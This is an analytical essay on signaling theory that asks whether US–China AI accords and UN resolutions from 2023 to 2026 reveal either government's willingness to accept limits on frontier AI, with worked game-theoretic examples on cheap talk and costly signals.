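# Costly and Cheap Signals in US–China AI Agreements and UN Resolutions

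## The accords and the preference they are asked to reveal

Since November 2023 the United States and China have reached a series of accords on artificial intelligence (AI). Their presidents have agreed to government talks on AI's risks, and their diplomats have co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. In 2024 the two presidents also affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. During the same three years both countries have raced to build the most capable AI systems, and the United States has limited the advanced chips that China can buy. The accords therefore raise the questions of whether either government would accept limits on its own most advanced AI if the other did too, and whether the accords help an outsider to tell.

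The latest accord shows why this is hard to answer. President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The meeting was warm, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported hand-holding and a brief hug. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that American AI labs needed to keep their technological lead and that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. On the Monday of that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

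This mixture goes back to the first accord. At Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. Biden emphasized at the same meeting that the two countries were in competition, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). When the talks took place in Geneva six months later, the American delegation complained of Chinese misuse of AI, as the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) confirms. The Chinese delegation complained of American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. That July, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its help with a Chinese resolution on AI. On the same occasion, he attacked a proposed US rule on investment in Chinese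 AI and chips, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

This record of accords alongside a race is consistent with two explanations. Both governments may want to slow down together but not trust each other enough to try, or each may want to win and agree to whatever does not get in the way.

### The record from Woodside to Shenzhen

Most of these events are accords only in a loose sense. The two UN resolutions have a formal text, but the public knows about the meetings mainly from *readouts*, the summaries that each government publishes on its own, and two readouts of one meeting can differ. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, a Chinese spokesman told reporters that the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*,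 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same summit lists aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI, although Bessent had already spoken publicly of the dialogue (The Star, *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*, 2026).

The two governments' accounts of the Washington summit in September 2026 matched better. Both announced a dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese readout. The American fact sheet uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which the Trump administration has used since 2026 to mean AI in general, not a future system that surpasses humans. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes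 intelligence sound "fake".

The accounts of Shenzhen also differ. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), carried by Guangming Online, that Xi called on the two countries to keep AI under human control and that Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. The report quoted neither leader on military AI and did not mention the agreement that Bessent described.

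The pledge on nuclear weapons dates from a meeting in Lima in November 2024. Its wording comes from the White House readout of that meeting, which also confirms that each country co-sponsored the other's UN resolution.

| Date and place | Who signed or spoke | Outcome on AI | Binding? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside | Biden and Xi | Government talks on the risks of advanced AI | No: readouts only | White House |
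| 21 March 2024, UN General Assembly | United States as lead sponsor; 123 co-sponsors, including China | Resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | No: non-binding resolution | ABC News |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Officials of both governments | Exchange of views on AI risk and safety | No: no agreement announced | White House |
| 1 July 2024, UN General Assembly | China as lead sponsor; more than 140 sponsors, including the United States | Resolution on helping developing countries to build and use AI | No: non-binding resolution | ABC News |
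| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No: readouts only | White House |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Launch of a government dialogue on AI | No: statements by officials | China's Foreign Ministry |
| September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Super Intelligence Dialogue; channel for AI incidents | No: separate summaries | The Korea Times |
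| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi; Bessent announced the outcome | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | No: spoken announcement | AsiaOne |

### Two types of government

*Frontier restraint* means that a government accepts limits it would not otherwise accept on developing or deploying the most capable AI systems. A cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model would count, as would a mandatory wait before release. Chip export controls do not count, because they limit the other side. A delay the government wanted anyway, for instance to fix a faulty system, does not count either.

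Suppose each government either restrains itself in this sense or does not. For each government, there are four possible outcomes: both restrain themselves, it alone does, the other alone does, or neither does. A government's *type* is how it privately ranks these outcomes. A *restraint-preferring* government ranks mutual restraint above a lead of its own, and a *lead-preferring* government does the reverse. In the table below, 4 marks the best outcome for a government and 1 the worst.

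| Outcome | Lead-preferring government | Restraint-preferring government |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Only you restrain (I gain a lead) | 4 | 3 |
| Neither restrains (we race) | 2 | 2 |
| Only I restrain (I fall behind) | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

If the other side restrains, the lead-preferring government gets 3 by restraining too and 4 by racing. If the other side races, it gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. It therefore does better by racing, whatever it expects the other side to do. These are the payoffs of the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after two suspects who each gain by confessing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed.

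A government that prefers restraint gets 4 if it matches the other side's restraint and 3 if it exploits it. If the other side races, it still does better to race too, getting 2 rather than 1. It therefore restrains if it expects the other side to, and races otherwise. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts can catch a stag, but a hunter who suspects that the others will leave does better to chase a hare.

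How confident must a restraint-preferring government be? Let *q* be the probability it gives to the other side's restraint. Write M for the value it puts on mutual restraint, L for a lead of its own, R for a race and B for falling behind, so that M > L > R > B. Restraining is worth *q*M + (1 − *q*)B on average, and not restraining is worth *q*L + (1 − *q*)R. Restraint is the better choice when

*q* > (R − B) / ((R − B) + (M − L)).

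R − B is the harm of restraining alone, and M − L is the government's gain from joining the other side's restraint instead of exploiting it. If we treat the ranks in the table as values, both terms equal 1, and the government restrains when it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. If the harm of restraining alone is nine times as large as the gain, the government needs to be more than 90% sure that the other side will restrain. For a lead-preferring government, M − L is negative, so it won't restrain even if it is certain that the other side will.

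Two consequences matter for reading the accords. First, racing does not prove that a government prefers a lead. A government that prefers restraint will also race if it doubts its rival, and two such governments can race each other for years, each taking the other's conduct as confirmation of its fears. Second, both types rank mutual restraint above a race, 3 to 2 in one column and 4 to 2 in the other, so a government that prefers a lead can sincerely say it would rather see both sides stop than both sides race. The types differ only in whether they prefer to race or show restraint once the other side has actually restrained itself, so evidence about a government's type has to bear on that choice.

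The model describes a single choice, but governments choose repeatedly, and a lead-preferring government that expects its rival to notice and retaliate may still restrain itself. Some governments might even prefer a race to mutual restraint. They would also count as lead-preferring, but the two sides would then have no bargain to make. Officials within a government can also disagree. AsiaOne reported that Bessent had spoken publicly of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions before playing them down after Shenzhen. The American government's type may also have changed in January 2025, when Trump succeeded Biden. The first five entries in the chronology fall under Biden and the last three under Trump, while Xi has led China throughout.

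### Signals and beliefs

Others can't observe a government's type directly, so they have to infer it from what the government says and does. Signaling theory covers such inferences, and the example of buying a used car can introduce its vocabulary.

The seller (the *sender*) knows whether the car is sound, but the buyer (the *receiver*) does not. There are two types of sender, those selling sound cars and those selling faulty ones. A *signal* is anything the seller says or does from which the buyer draws conclusions about the seller's type. The buyer starts with a *prior belief*, for example that half of such cars are sound, and updates it to a *posterior belief* using what they learned from the signal.

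Suppose the seller says that the car runs beautifully. Sellers of faulty cars say this just as often as sellers of sound ones, so the probability that the car is sound stays at 50%. Suppose instead that the seller agrees to let the buyer's own mechanic inspect the car, and that 90% of sellers with sound cars would agree but only 30% of sellers with faulty ones would. Of 100 sellers, 45 with sound cars and 15 with faulty cars would agree. If the seller agrees, the probability that the car is sound therefore rises to 45/60, or 75%.

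The figure that does the work is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the signal is from one type than from the other. Here it is 90/30, or 3. In general,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The buyer started with even odds and ended with odds of three to one. The seller's praise of the car had a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves any prior unchanged.

In the AI accords, each government is both a sender and a receiver, and allies, AI companies and the public are also receivers. These receivers may start from very different priors. An American official who is nearly certain that China wants a lead needs far stronger evidence to reach even odds than one who is undecided, though both should apply the same likelihood ratio. To estimate that ratio for a given accord, an observer has to compare how likely a government that prefers restraint was to agree to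 it with how likely a government that prefers a lead was to do so. The ratio depends heavily on whether the accord was *cheap talk*, a message that requires no sacrifice to send, binds no one and cannot be checked, or a *costly signal*, which requires a sacrifice that would deter some types of sender.

### Usefulness, compliance and revelation

Commentary on the accords often treats three questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether an accord is useful, whether the parties will keep it, and whether it reveals what they want.

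The value of the incident channel agreed in Washington is mainly practical. It could keep one government from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, and two governments that each prefer a lead would benefit from that as much as any others. Whether it will work is uncertain. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Fortune that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability more durable. More durable stability is a reason to value such accords whether or not either government would ever limit its own AI.

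The presidents promised talks at Woodside, and their officials held them in Geneva. Complying required only a meeting, so it is weak evidence of how either government would treat a promise to delay a powerful model. A broken promise is also ambiguous, because a government that prefers restraint may abandon an accord if it believes the other side is cheating, just as the hunter leaves the stag when he expects his partner to leave.

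An accord or action can also reveal a lot while achieving little. If one government halted a valuable AI project for three months and the other did not respond, the race would go on much as before, but the rival would have learned something. In diplomacy, it is more common for an accord to achieve a lot while revealing little. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two sides might begin with relatively easy subjects such as farm trade, since early results "can also build more mutual trust". Easy deals may well improve working relations, but they justify more trust in the other side's aims only if a government with different aims would not have made the same deal.

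The negotiators' task depends on each government's type. If both governments are restraint-preferring, they mainly need to convince each other of it, because each would then want to keep its limits for as long as it expected the other to. If either is lead-preferring, an agreement would also need inspections and penalties strong enough to make cheating unattractive.

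## Cheap talk: when a costless statement carries information

Most of what the American and Chinese governments have told each other about AI was costless to say. Economists and political scientists have found that such statements should still change a listener's mind under certain conditions, even when the speaker is a rival. Whether a statement about AI meets those conditions depends mainly on whether a government with different intentions or information would have said the same thing.

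### What counts as cheap talk

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes. "Costless" means only that sending the message leaves everyone's options and payoffs unchanged. The listener's reaction may still hurt the speaker badly. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) illustrates the difference with $100: a message is a costly signal if the speaker has to pay $100 to send it, but it is still cheap talk if it is free to send and leads the listener to take $100 from the speaker.

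A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whereas cheap talk may be sincere. A promise, which is a statement about what the speaker will do, is cheap talk if the speaker can break it without penalty, but not if the speaker would forfeit a deposit. A binding treaty creates legal obligations, often with inspections or penalties, and so changes what each party gains from its later choices. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economic theory paper, contrasts cheap talk with disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie because the listener can verify what they reveal. A government would be disclosing if it let foreign inspectors read the records of a training run instead of only describing the run to them.

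Bessent's announcement after Shenzhen fits the definition of cheap talk well because he made it in an interview, it binds neither government, and outsiders cannot see whether a human takes part in a military decision. The promise at Woodside to hold talks fits less well, because anyone could see whether officials met.

### How differing interests blur a message

A costless statement can carry information when the speaker and the listener want to avoid the same mistake. Trager gives the example of an applicant who could be hired as a pilot or, for less pay, as a flight attendant. The applicant has a reason to exaggerate, but claims about flying hours still deserve some belief, because an inexperienced applicant who lied would have to fly the plane.

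Usually, interests overlap only in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a speaker can convey in that case. Suppose a government department knows how much money a project needs, while the finance ministry knows only that the figure lies between $0 and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The ministry wants to grant exactly what the project needs. The department wants $10 million more than that, and the ministry knows it. Each side is less happy the further the grant is from the amount it wants.

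If the ministry believed the department's figures, the department would add $10 million to each. The ministry would expect this and subtract $10 million, so the department would add $20 million, and so on. The ministry therefore can't trust exact figures.

The ministry can trust rough claims. Suppose the department says only "small" or "large", and the ministry takes "small" to mean a need below $30 million. It grants the average of the range, so "small" brings $15 million and "large" brings $65 million. The department always wants $10 million more than it needs. If it needs $20 million, it wants $30 million, which is closer to the smaller grant, so it truthfully says "small". If it needs $35 million, it wants $45 million, which is closer to the larger grant, so it truthfully says "large". The boundary has to be $30 million because a department with exactly that need wants $40 million, which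 is halfway between the two grants, so it doesn't care which it gets. A department that needs less would still like to exaggerate a little, but it can only do so by saying "large", which would bring a grant further from the amount it wants.

How many ranges can the department's words distinguish? Let *b* be the gap between the two sides' wishes as a share of the whole scale, here 0.1. For a department at each boundary to be indifferent, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest range has width *w*, then *N* ranges fill the scale when

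*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *w* must be greater than zero, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. The largest possible *N* falls quickly as the gap *b* grows.

| Extra money the department wants | Most ranges its words can distinguish |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 7 |
| $5 million | 3 |
| $10 million | 2 |
| $25 million or more | 1 (the words convey nothing) |

Crawford and Sobel showed, under much more general assumptions than these, that the speaker's message amounts to naming a range. They also showed, with some further assumptions, that the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that there are equilibria in which the message names a range,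 but the theorem itself was correct.

There is always another equilibrium, in which words carry no information. Suppose the ministry ignores the department and grants $50 million whatever it hears. The department then has no reason to match its words to its needs, and if it doesn't, the ministry is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when two people share a language and neither has a reason to lie. They argue that real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But babbling is easy to imagine between suspicious governments. If officials in Washington treat every Chinese statement on AI as propaganda, officials in Beijing have little reason to make their statements precise, and vague statements give Washington more reason to dismiss them. A statement's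 failure to change minds therefore doesn't prove that it could not have done so.

A vague statement can still be informative. "Large" is vague, but it tells the ministry something because departments with small needs do not say it. If every department said "large", the ministry would learn nothing. The AI accords are also vague, and whether they are informative depends on whether a government that preferred to have a lead would have declined to agree to them.

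### Wanting to be believed

Governments often state their intentions, and Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for such statements. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two friends want to eat together and don't much mind where. If one says which restaurant she is driving to, her message passes both tests. If her friend believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too, and she would gain nothing by sending him to the wrong place.

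Farrell and Rabin show that a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. The speaker would gain by breaking the promise even if the listener believed it, and wants the listener to believe it whether or not the speaker plans to keep it.

The stag hunt is more interesting because each player wants to cooperate if the other does. The game theorist Robert Aumann used the following version in 1990, and Farrell and Rabin retell it with hunters called Artemis and Calliope. Each cell gives Artemis's payoff, then Calliope's.

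| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. The message is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But the message is not self-signaling, because Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even if she had already decided to hunt rabbits. She would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and 7 if Calliope competed with her for rabbits. Calliope knows that Artemis would send the same message in either case, and Aumann concluded that Calliope should learn nothing from it.

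Artemis would rather share a stag, but she may hunt rabbits if she doubts that Calliope will hunt stag. In the formula from the previous section, the harm of cooperating alone is 7 − 0 = 7 and the gain from joining the other's cooperation is 9 − 8 = 1. Artemis should therefore hunt stag only if she is more than 7/8, or 87.5%, sure that Calliope will. If she is only 80% sure, she should hunt rabbits, but she still hopes that Calliope will hunt stag.

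Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on stag. They also note that speaking can change the speaker's own incentives, because it changes what she expects the listener to do. Suppose Artemis decides what to hunt only after speaking. If she thinks Calliope believed her, hunting stag is now her best choice, and Calliope can infer this. Aumann's argument is strongest when the speaker has decided before speaking. In the laboratory, *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* found support for Aumann's view that such agreements are fragile.

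### "We favour restraint"

Calliope knows that Artemis likes stag best, but governments discussing AI don't know which outcome the other likes best. The table below uses the ranks from the previous section, where 4 is best, and shows what a government gains if its words persuade the other side to restrain itself.

| Speaker's type | What the speaker plans | Result if the other side races | Result if the other side restrains |
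|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint-preferring | Restrain | 1 | 4 |
| Restraint-preferring | Race | 2 | 3 |
| Lead-preferring | Restrain | 1 | 3 |
| Lead-preferring | Race | 2 | 4 |

In every row, the speaker does better if the other side restrains itself. A government therefore has a reason to say "we favour restraint" whatever its type or plans, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A government that prefers restraint would want to keep a promise to restrain itself if the other side believed the promise and responded in kind. But "we favour restraint" does not specify what the government would have to do to keep such a promise.

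A government that would rather have a lead than mutual restraint can still truthfully say that it prefers mutual restraint to a race. Trager notes the political scientist Robert Jervis's suggestion that statements may be credible if leaders have moral qualms about lying. Such qualms do not help here, because a scrupulous leader could make this statement whether or not the government would rather have a lead.

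Talk could still help two governments that were already nearly sure of each other's type. Suppose Washington thinks China's government is 60% likely to be restraint-preferring, and Beijing offers to restrain itself if Washington does. Even if Washington is certain that a restraint-preferring government would keep its word, it can't put the chance of Chinese restraint above 60%, because a lead-preferring government would make the same promise and break it. With Aumann's payoffs, Washington needs to be 87.5% sure of Chinese restraint, so it races. If it had started at 95%, the same offer might have been enough, because the remaining obstacle would have been each side's doubt about what the other expected. Talk can remove that doubt much more easily than doubt about what the other side wants.

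Farrell and Rabin discuss a business offer that closely resembles a proposal for mutual restraint. One of two competing firms tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each firm would respond to cheating by returning to full competition, the offer is self-committing, because each does best by keeping its side as long as the other does. It is not self-signaling, because a firm that meant to cheat would also want its rival to cut output, if only for one period. Even so, they say antitrust law has good reason to discourage such talk, and experiments generally support the view that it helps firms collude.

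They add that the offer would become self-signaling if cheating left a firm sufficiently worse off than if it had never made the offer. A firm that planned to cheat would then do better not to make it. Something similar could hold between governments if a rival that felt cheated responded with harsher trade restrictions or a faster military build-up than it would otherwise have chosen. This would deter a false offer only if the rival could recognize cheating.

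### A reputation for honesty

*The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) presents a theory of diplomacy as cheap talk between states that face one dispute after another. A state caught bluffing becomes less able to communicate and less likely to get what it wants in the near future. Honesty about the current dispute keeps a state credible in the next one, which may matter more.

Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, also argue that credibility comes from the future benefits of an honest record. In their model, others believe a diplomatic statement only if the country or leader making it has a record of honesty. According to Trager's summary of their work, democratic elections give leaders another reason not to bluff, because voters have grounds to replace a leader whom other countries no longer believe.

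A simplified calculation shows what such theories require. Let *G* be what a government gains from a lie that others believe, *d* the chance that they find it out, and *V* the value of their trust in later disputes. Honesty pays when

*d* × *V* > *G*.

Suppose the lie is worth 10 and future trust is worth 15. If others have an 80% chance of finding out, the expected loss is 12 and the government tells the truth. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 3 and the government lies.

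Scholars disagree about how much attention governments pay to each other's records. Trager lists several critics of reputational theories but thinks the historical evidence supports the theories. The United States and China also bargain over trade and Taiwan and may need to calm a military crisis. If Trager is right, they therefore have good reason to protect their credibility, and *V* could well be large.

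The weak point is *d*. If a leader says that AI should remain under human control, it is hard to name an observation that would prove the statement insincere. A more powerful model would not, since its developer can say that humans control it. A secret military system might, but the other side would have to discover it and show how it worked. A statement that neither government would release a model trained above a given amount of computing power before a given date would be easier to check, because a release is public. Even then, the rival might not learn about a model used only in secret.

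The effect of the record Guisinger and Smith describe also depends on whether it belongs to the country or its leader. If it belongs to the country, Trump inherited whatever credibility Biden had earned or lost on AI. If it belongs to the leader, it started afresh in January 2025, and a Chinese official deciding how far to trust an American promise about models several years away has to consider who will be president by then. This is less of a problem for Americans judging China because Xi has a long tenure.

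The accords could still help to build a record of honest reporting. If one government used the incident channel agreed in Washington to report a serious AI failure truthfully, and the other could confirm the report from its own sources, later incident reports through the channel would deserve more trust. This record would be a much weaker reason to believe the same government's account of its long-term aims, where the gains from deception are larger and the chance of exposure is smaller.

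### The risk of provoking the other side

In autumn 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately and very delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The reply was costless and did not bind Germany to act. Trager argues that it was also too noncommittal to put Germany's reputation at stake. Yet from then on, Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

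Trager argues that the reply carried information because it was dangerous to send. If Russia saw Germany as an obstacle, it might have allied itself with France, Germany's main enemy. Germany would not have taken that risk if it cared little about Austria, so Russia could infer that Germany cared a lot.

In his model, one state decides whether to threaten another over a disputed action. The target then decides whether to take the action and whether to prepare for conflict, for instance by arming or finding allies. Finally, each side decides whether to fight. If preparations have no effect, threats can't influence the target. Every state would then threaten, since it would gain from looking tough and could back down later. If preparations do have an effect, a bluffing state may face a stronger enemy or an attack.

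In Trager's worked example, the target's preparation cuts the threatening state's chance of winning a war from 50% to 30%. The target starts with a 14% belief that the other state would fight over the issue. States that would fight always threaten, as do some that are bluffing, but those with the highest costs of war stay silent. After a threat, the target's belief rises to 31%, a likelihood ratio of a little under 3, and it backs down 66% of the time. Without a threat, its belief falls to zero and it never backs down. A purely verbal threat is therefore quite strong evidence in this model, although the target still thinks the other state probably would not fight.

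The mechanism fails if threats carry too little risk, because bluffers then make them too. It also fails if the target is very likely to prepare instead of conceding, because then even a state that is ready to fight keeps quiet. Trager gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. If Israel had warned Iraq beforehand, Iraq would most likely have mobilized its air defences rather than stopped building the reactor.

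The friendly statements in the AI accords involve different incentives from threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that states making threats want their aims to look less compatible with the other side's, while states offering reassurance want them to look more compatible. A state with hostile aims has a strong reason to offer reassurance too, because it avoids opposition now and can exploit the other side later. Yoder argues that this is a particular problem with rising powers, which may cooperate while they are weak and stop when they are strong. AI could make either the United States or China much stronger, so the problem applies to both.

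For a friendly statement to carry information as the silence does in Trager's example, a lead-preferring government would need some reason to announce its aims. A threatening state has one, because it hopes to win a concession. But a government that told its rival it meant to win the AI race would more likely cause the rival to speed up. It is in much the same position as Israel before Osirak and does better to say something reassuring.

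Yoder reports that in models of reassurance, states with the most extreme aims often do not hide them, because they would rather pursue them at once. Even a costless friendly statement is therefore some evidence against the most aggressive kind of government. The effect is small if such governments are rare. For example, if all restraint-preferring governments and 95% of lead-preferring ones would make the statement, its likelihood ratio is 100/95, or about 1.05. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the government preferred restraint should raise that to about 51%.

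By Trager's reasoning, an observer could learn more from an unfriendly remark. Bessent's insistence after Shenzhen that American labs keep their lead might encourage China to race harder, and a government willing to accept that risk may well want the lead. But Bessent was speaking on American television, where such words may be popular with voters and investors, and a restraint-preferring government that distrusted China could have said the same. His remark is only modest evidence that the American government is lead-preferring, though it is probably better evidence about the government's type than the agreement he was announcing.

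## Costly signals: what must be paid, and by whom

A government that wants the lead in AI can make the same reassuring statements as one that wants restraint, because neither gives up anything by making them. Requiring the sender to give something up can change this, but only if a liar would have to give up more than an honest sender. Economists first worked out this condition for people looking for jobs.

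### Sorting applicants by what they will pay

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones when hiring. A poor worker produces 1 unit of value and a good worker produces 2. Applicants can get education, which does not affect their output in this example. Counting money, time and effort, *y* units of education cost a poor worker *y* and a good worker *y*/2.

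Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the standard raises any applicant's wage by 1. Poor workers won't meet it if it costs them more than 1, so *y*\* must be above 1. Good workers, whose cost is *y*\*/2, will meet it if that is less than 1, so *y*\* must be below 2. With a standard of 1.5, the education costs a poor worker 1.5 and a good worker 0.75. Only good workers get it, and the employer is right to pay them more, although they learned nothing useful.

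Game theorists call this outcome *separating*, because the two types send different signals and so reveal themselves. Both types would meet a standard of 0.5, and neither would meet a standard of 3. Either outcome is *pooling*, because everyone does the same thing and the employer learns nothing.

Any education standard within the working range separates the two types of worker equally well, so raising it from 1.2 to 1.9 costs good workers more while giving the employer no new information. If education cost both types the same, no standard would separate them. Spence calls this difference in cost the "critical assumption".

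The same reasoning applies to a government that says it prefers restraint. Let *B* be what it gains if its rival believes it, for instance because the rival slows down too. Let *c*<sub>R</sub> be the cost of the signal to a restraint-preferring government and *c*<sub>L</sub> its cost to a lead-preferring one. The signal separates the types when

*c*<sub>R</sub> < *B* < *c*<sub>L</sub>.

If *B* is 10, a restraint-preferring government with a cost of 6 gains 4 by sending the signal, while a lead-preferring one with a cost of 14 would lose 4. The table keeps *B* at 10 and varies the costs.

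| Cost if restraint-preferring | Cost if lead-preferring | Who sends the signal | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both types | Nothing |
| 6 | 6 | Both types | Nothing |
| 14 | 14 | Neither type | Nothing |
| 6 | 14 | Only the restraint-preferring | The sender's type |
| 0 | 14 | Only the restraint-preferring | The sender's type |

A signal can be perfectly informative even if it costs an honest government nothing, as long as sending it would cost a dishonest government more than it would gain. If the signal costs both governments the same, it is no more informative than a free one.

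The same step can be more costly for one type of government than for the other because they value what they give up differently. Suppose a government stops its laboratories from training more powerful models for six months. Either type loses some revenue and runs the risk that others will carry on. A lead-preferring government also gives up six months of the lead it wanted, which a restraint-preferring government values less. The step is a signal only if the government could have done otherwise, so a country that cannot obtain enough chips to exceed a limit shows nothing about its preferences by staying under it.

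The gain from being trusted may also differ between the types. A lead-preferring government might expect to race ahead while its trusting rival holds back, and value that at 16. A cost of 14 would then no longer deter it. Yoder explains that deterrence depends on the net cost to a dishonest sender, which is the signal's cost minus the gain from deception. If a short lead in AI could become a lasting advantage, that gain would be very large, and a signal of restraint would have to cost a dishonest government a great deal to deter it.

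### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their signals costly. They can *sink costs* by paying up front, as when they mobilize troops, or *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't keep their word. For example, a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose voters' support, a penalty political scientists call an *audience cost*. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon also noted the puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in the models does not seem to operate in every real case.

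Tied hands appeal to an honest sender because a government that keeps its promise never incurs the penalty of 14 for breaking it. But a government that prefers restraint might want to abandon its limits because its rival was cheating, and it would then incur the penalty too. It would therefore want the penalty to lapse in that case, and both sides would need some way to establish whether the rival had cheated.

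Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two categories differ in both timing and conditionality. The sender bears sunk costs when it signals, whatever it does later, but bears tied-hands costs in the future, depending on what it does. Varying timing and conditionality separately gives two more categories. *Installment costs* fall in the future whatever the sender does. *Reducible costs* fall when the sender signals, but it can recover some or all of them by keeping its word. The examples below are hypothetical.

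| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Arms-control example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens later | Destroying working missiles | Deleting a valuable, half-trained model |
| Reducible cost | Now, with some recovery if it keeps its word | Converting a weapons factory to make civilian goods, whose sales repay the cost if it stays civilian | Refitting a data centre so that it can serve customers with existing models but not train new ones |
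| Installment cost | Over time, whatever happens later | Hosting and paying for foreign inspectors for ten years | Maintaining an inspected register of AI chips for ten years |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A treaty whose violation triggers sanctions | A deposit that the government forfeits if one of its laboratories exceeds an agreed training limit |

Many real signals combine several of these. Quek's main example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building it is a sunk cost, and running it, at an estimated $260 million a year, is an installment cost. If a sender can stop paying installments, it may also have to tie its hands to make the later payments believable.

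Reducible costs explain why some actions that look cheap still impress an opponent. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of personnel from the US base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba. The evacuation did little to improve the chances of winning a war, but it would have made a war less painful, so it was worth more to a president who was ready to fight.

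Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments do not commonly tie their hands. They make flexible commitments instead, because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. His subject is threats, but a government considering limits on AI has a similar worry, since it could be bound while a rival secretly ignored the limits. If Reiter is right, a demand for an exit clause is poor evidence that a government prefers a lead to restraint, because a government that prefers restraint would probably demand one too.

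### The theory comes to AI policy

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They examined military AI, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and companies' decisions about releasing large language models. They worried mainly that governments might misread each other and escalate a conflict by accident, so they treated costly signals as a way to communicate clearly, not only as a way to show a preference for restraint.

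This difference matters when applying CSET's examples to the US–China accords. CSET correctly counts large investments in AI testing facilities as sunk costs. But a government that wants to win also needs reliable AI systems, so it might build the same facilities just as willingly. A rival could then infer very little from the spending about whether the government would accept limits.

The report also lists votes in multilateral bodies as a way of tying hands. A vote ties a government's hands only if somebody would notice the government acting against it and impose a penalty. Some votes probably meet that condition, but a vote for a broad principle compatible with almost any conduct does not.

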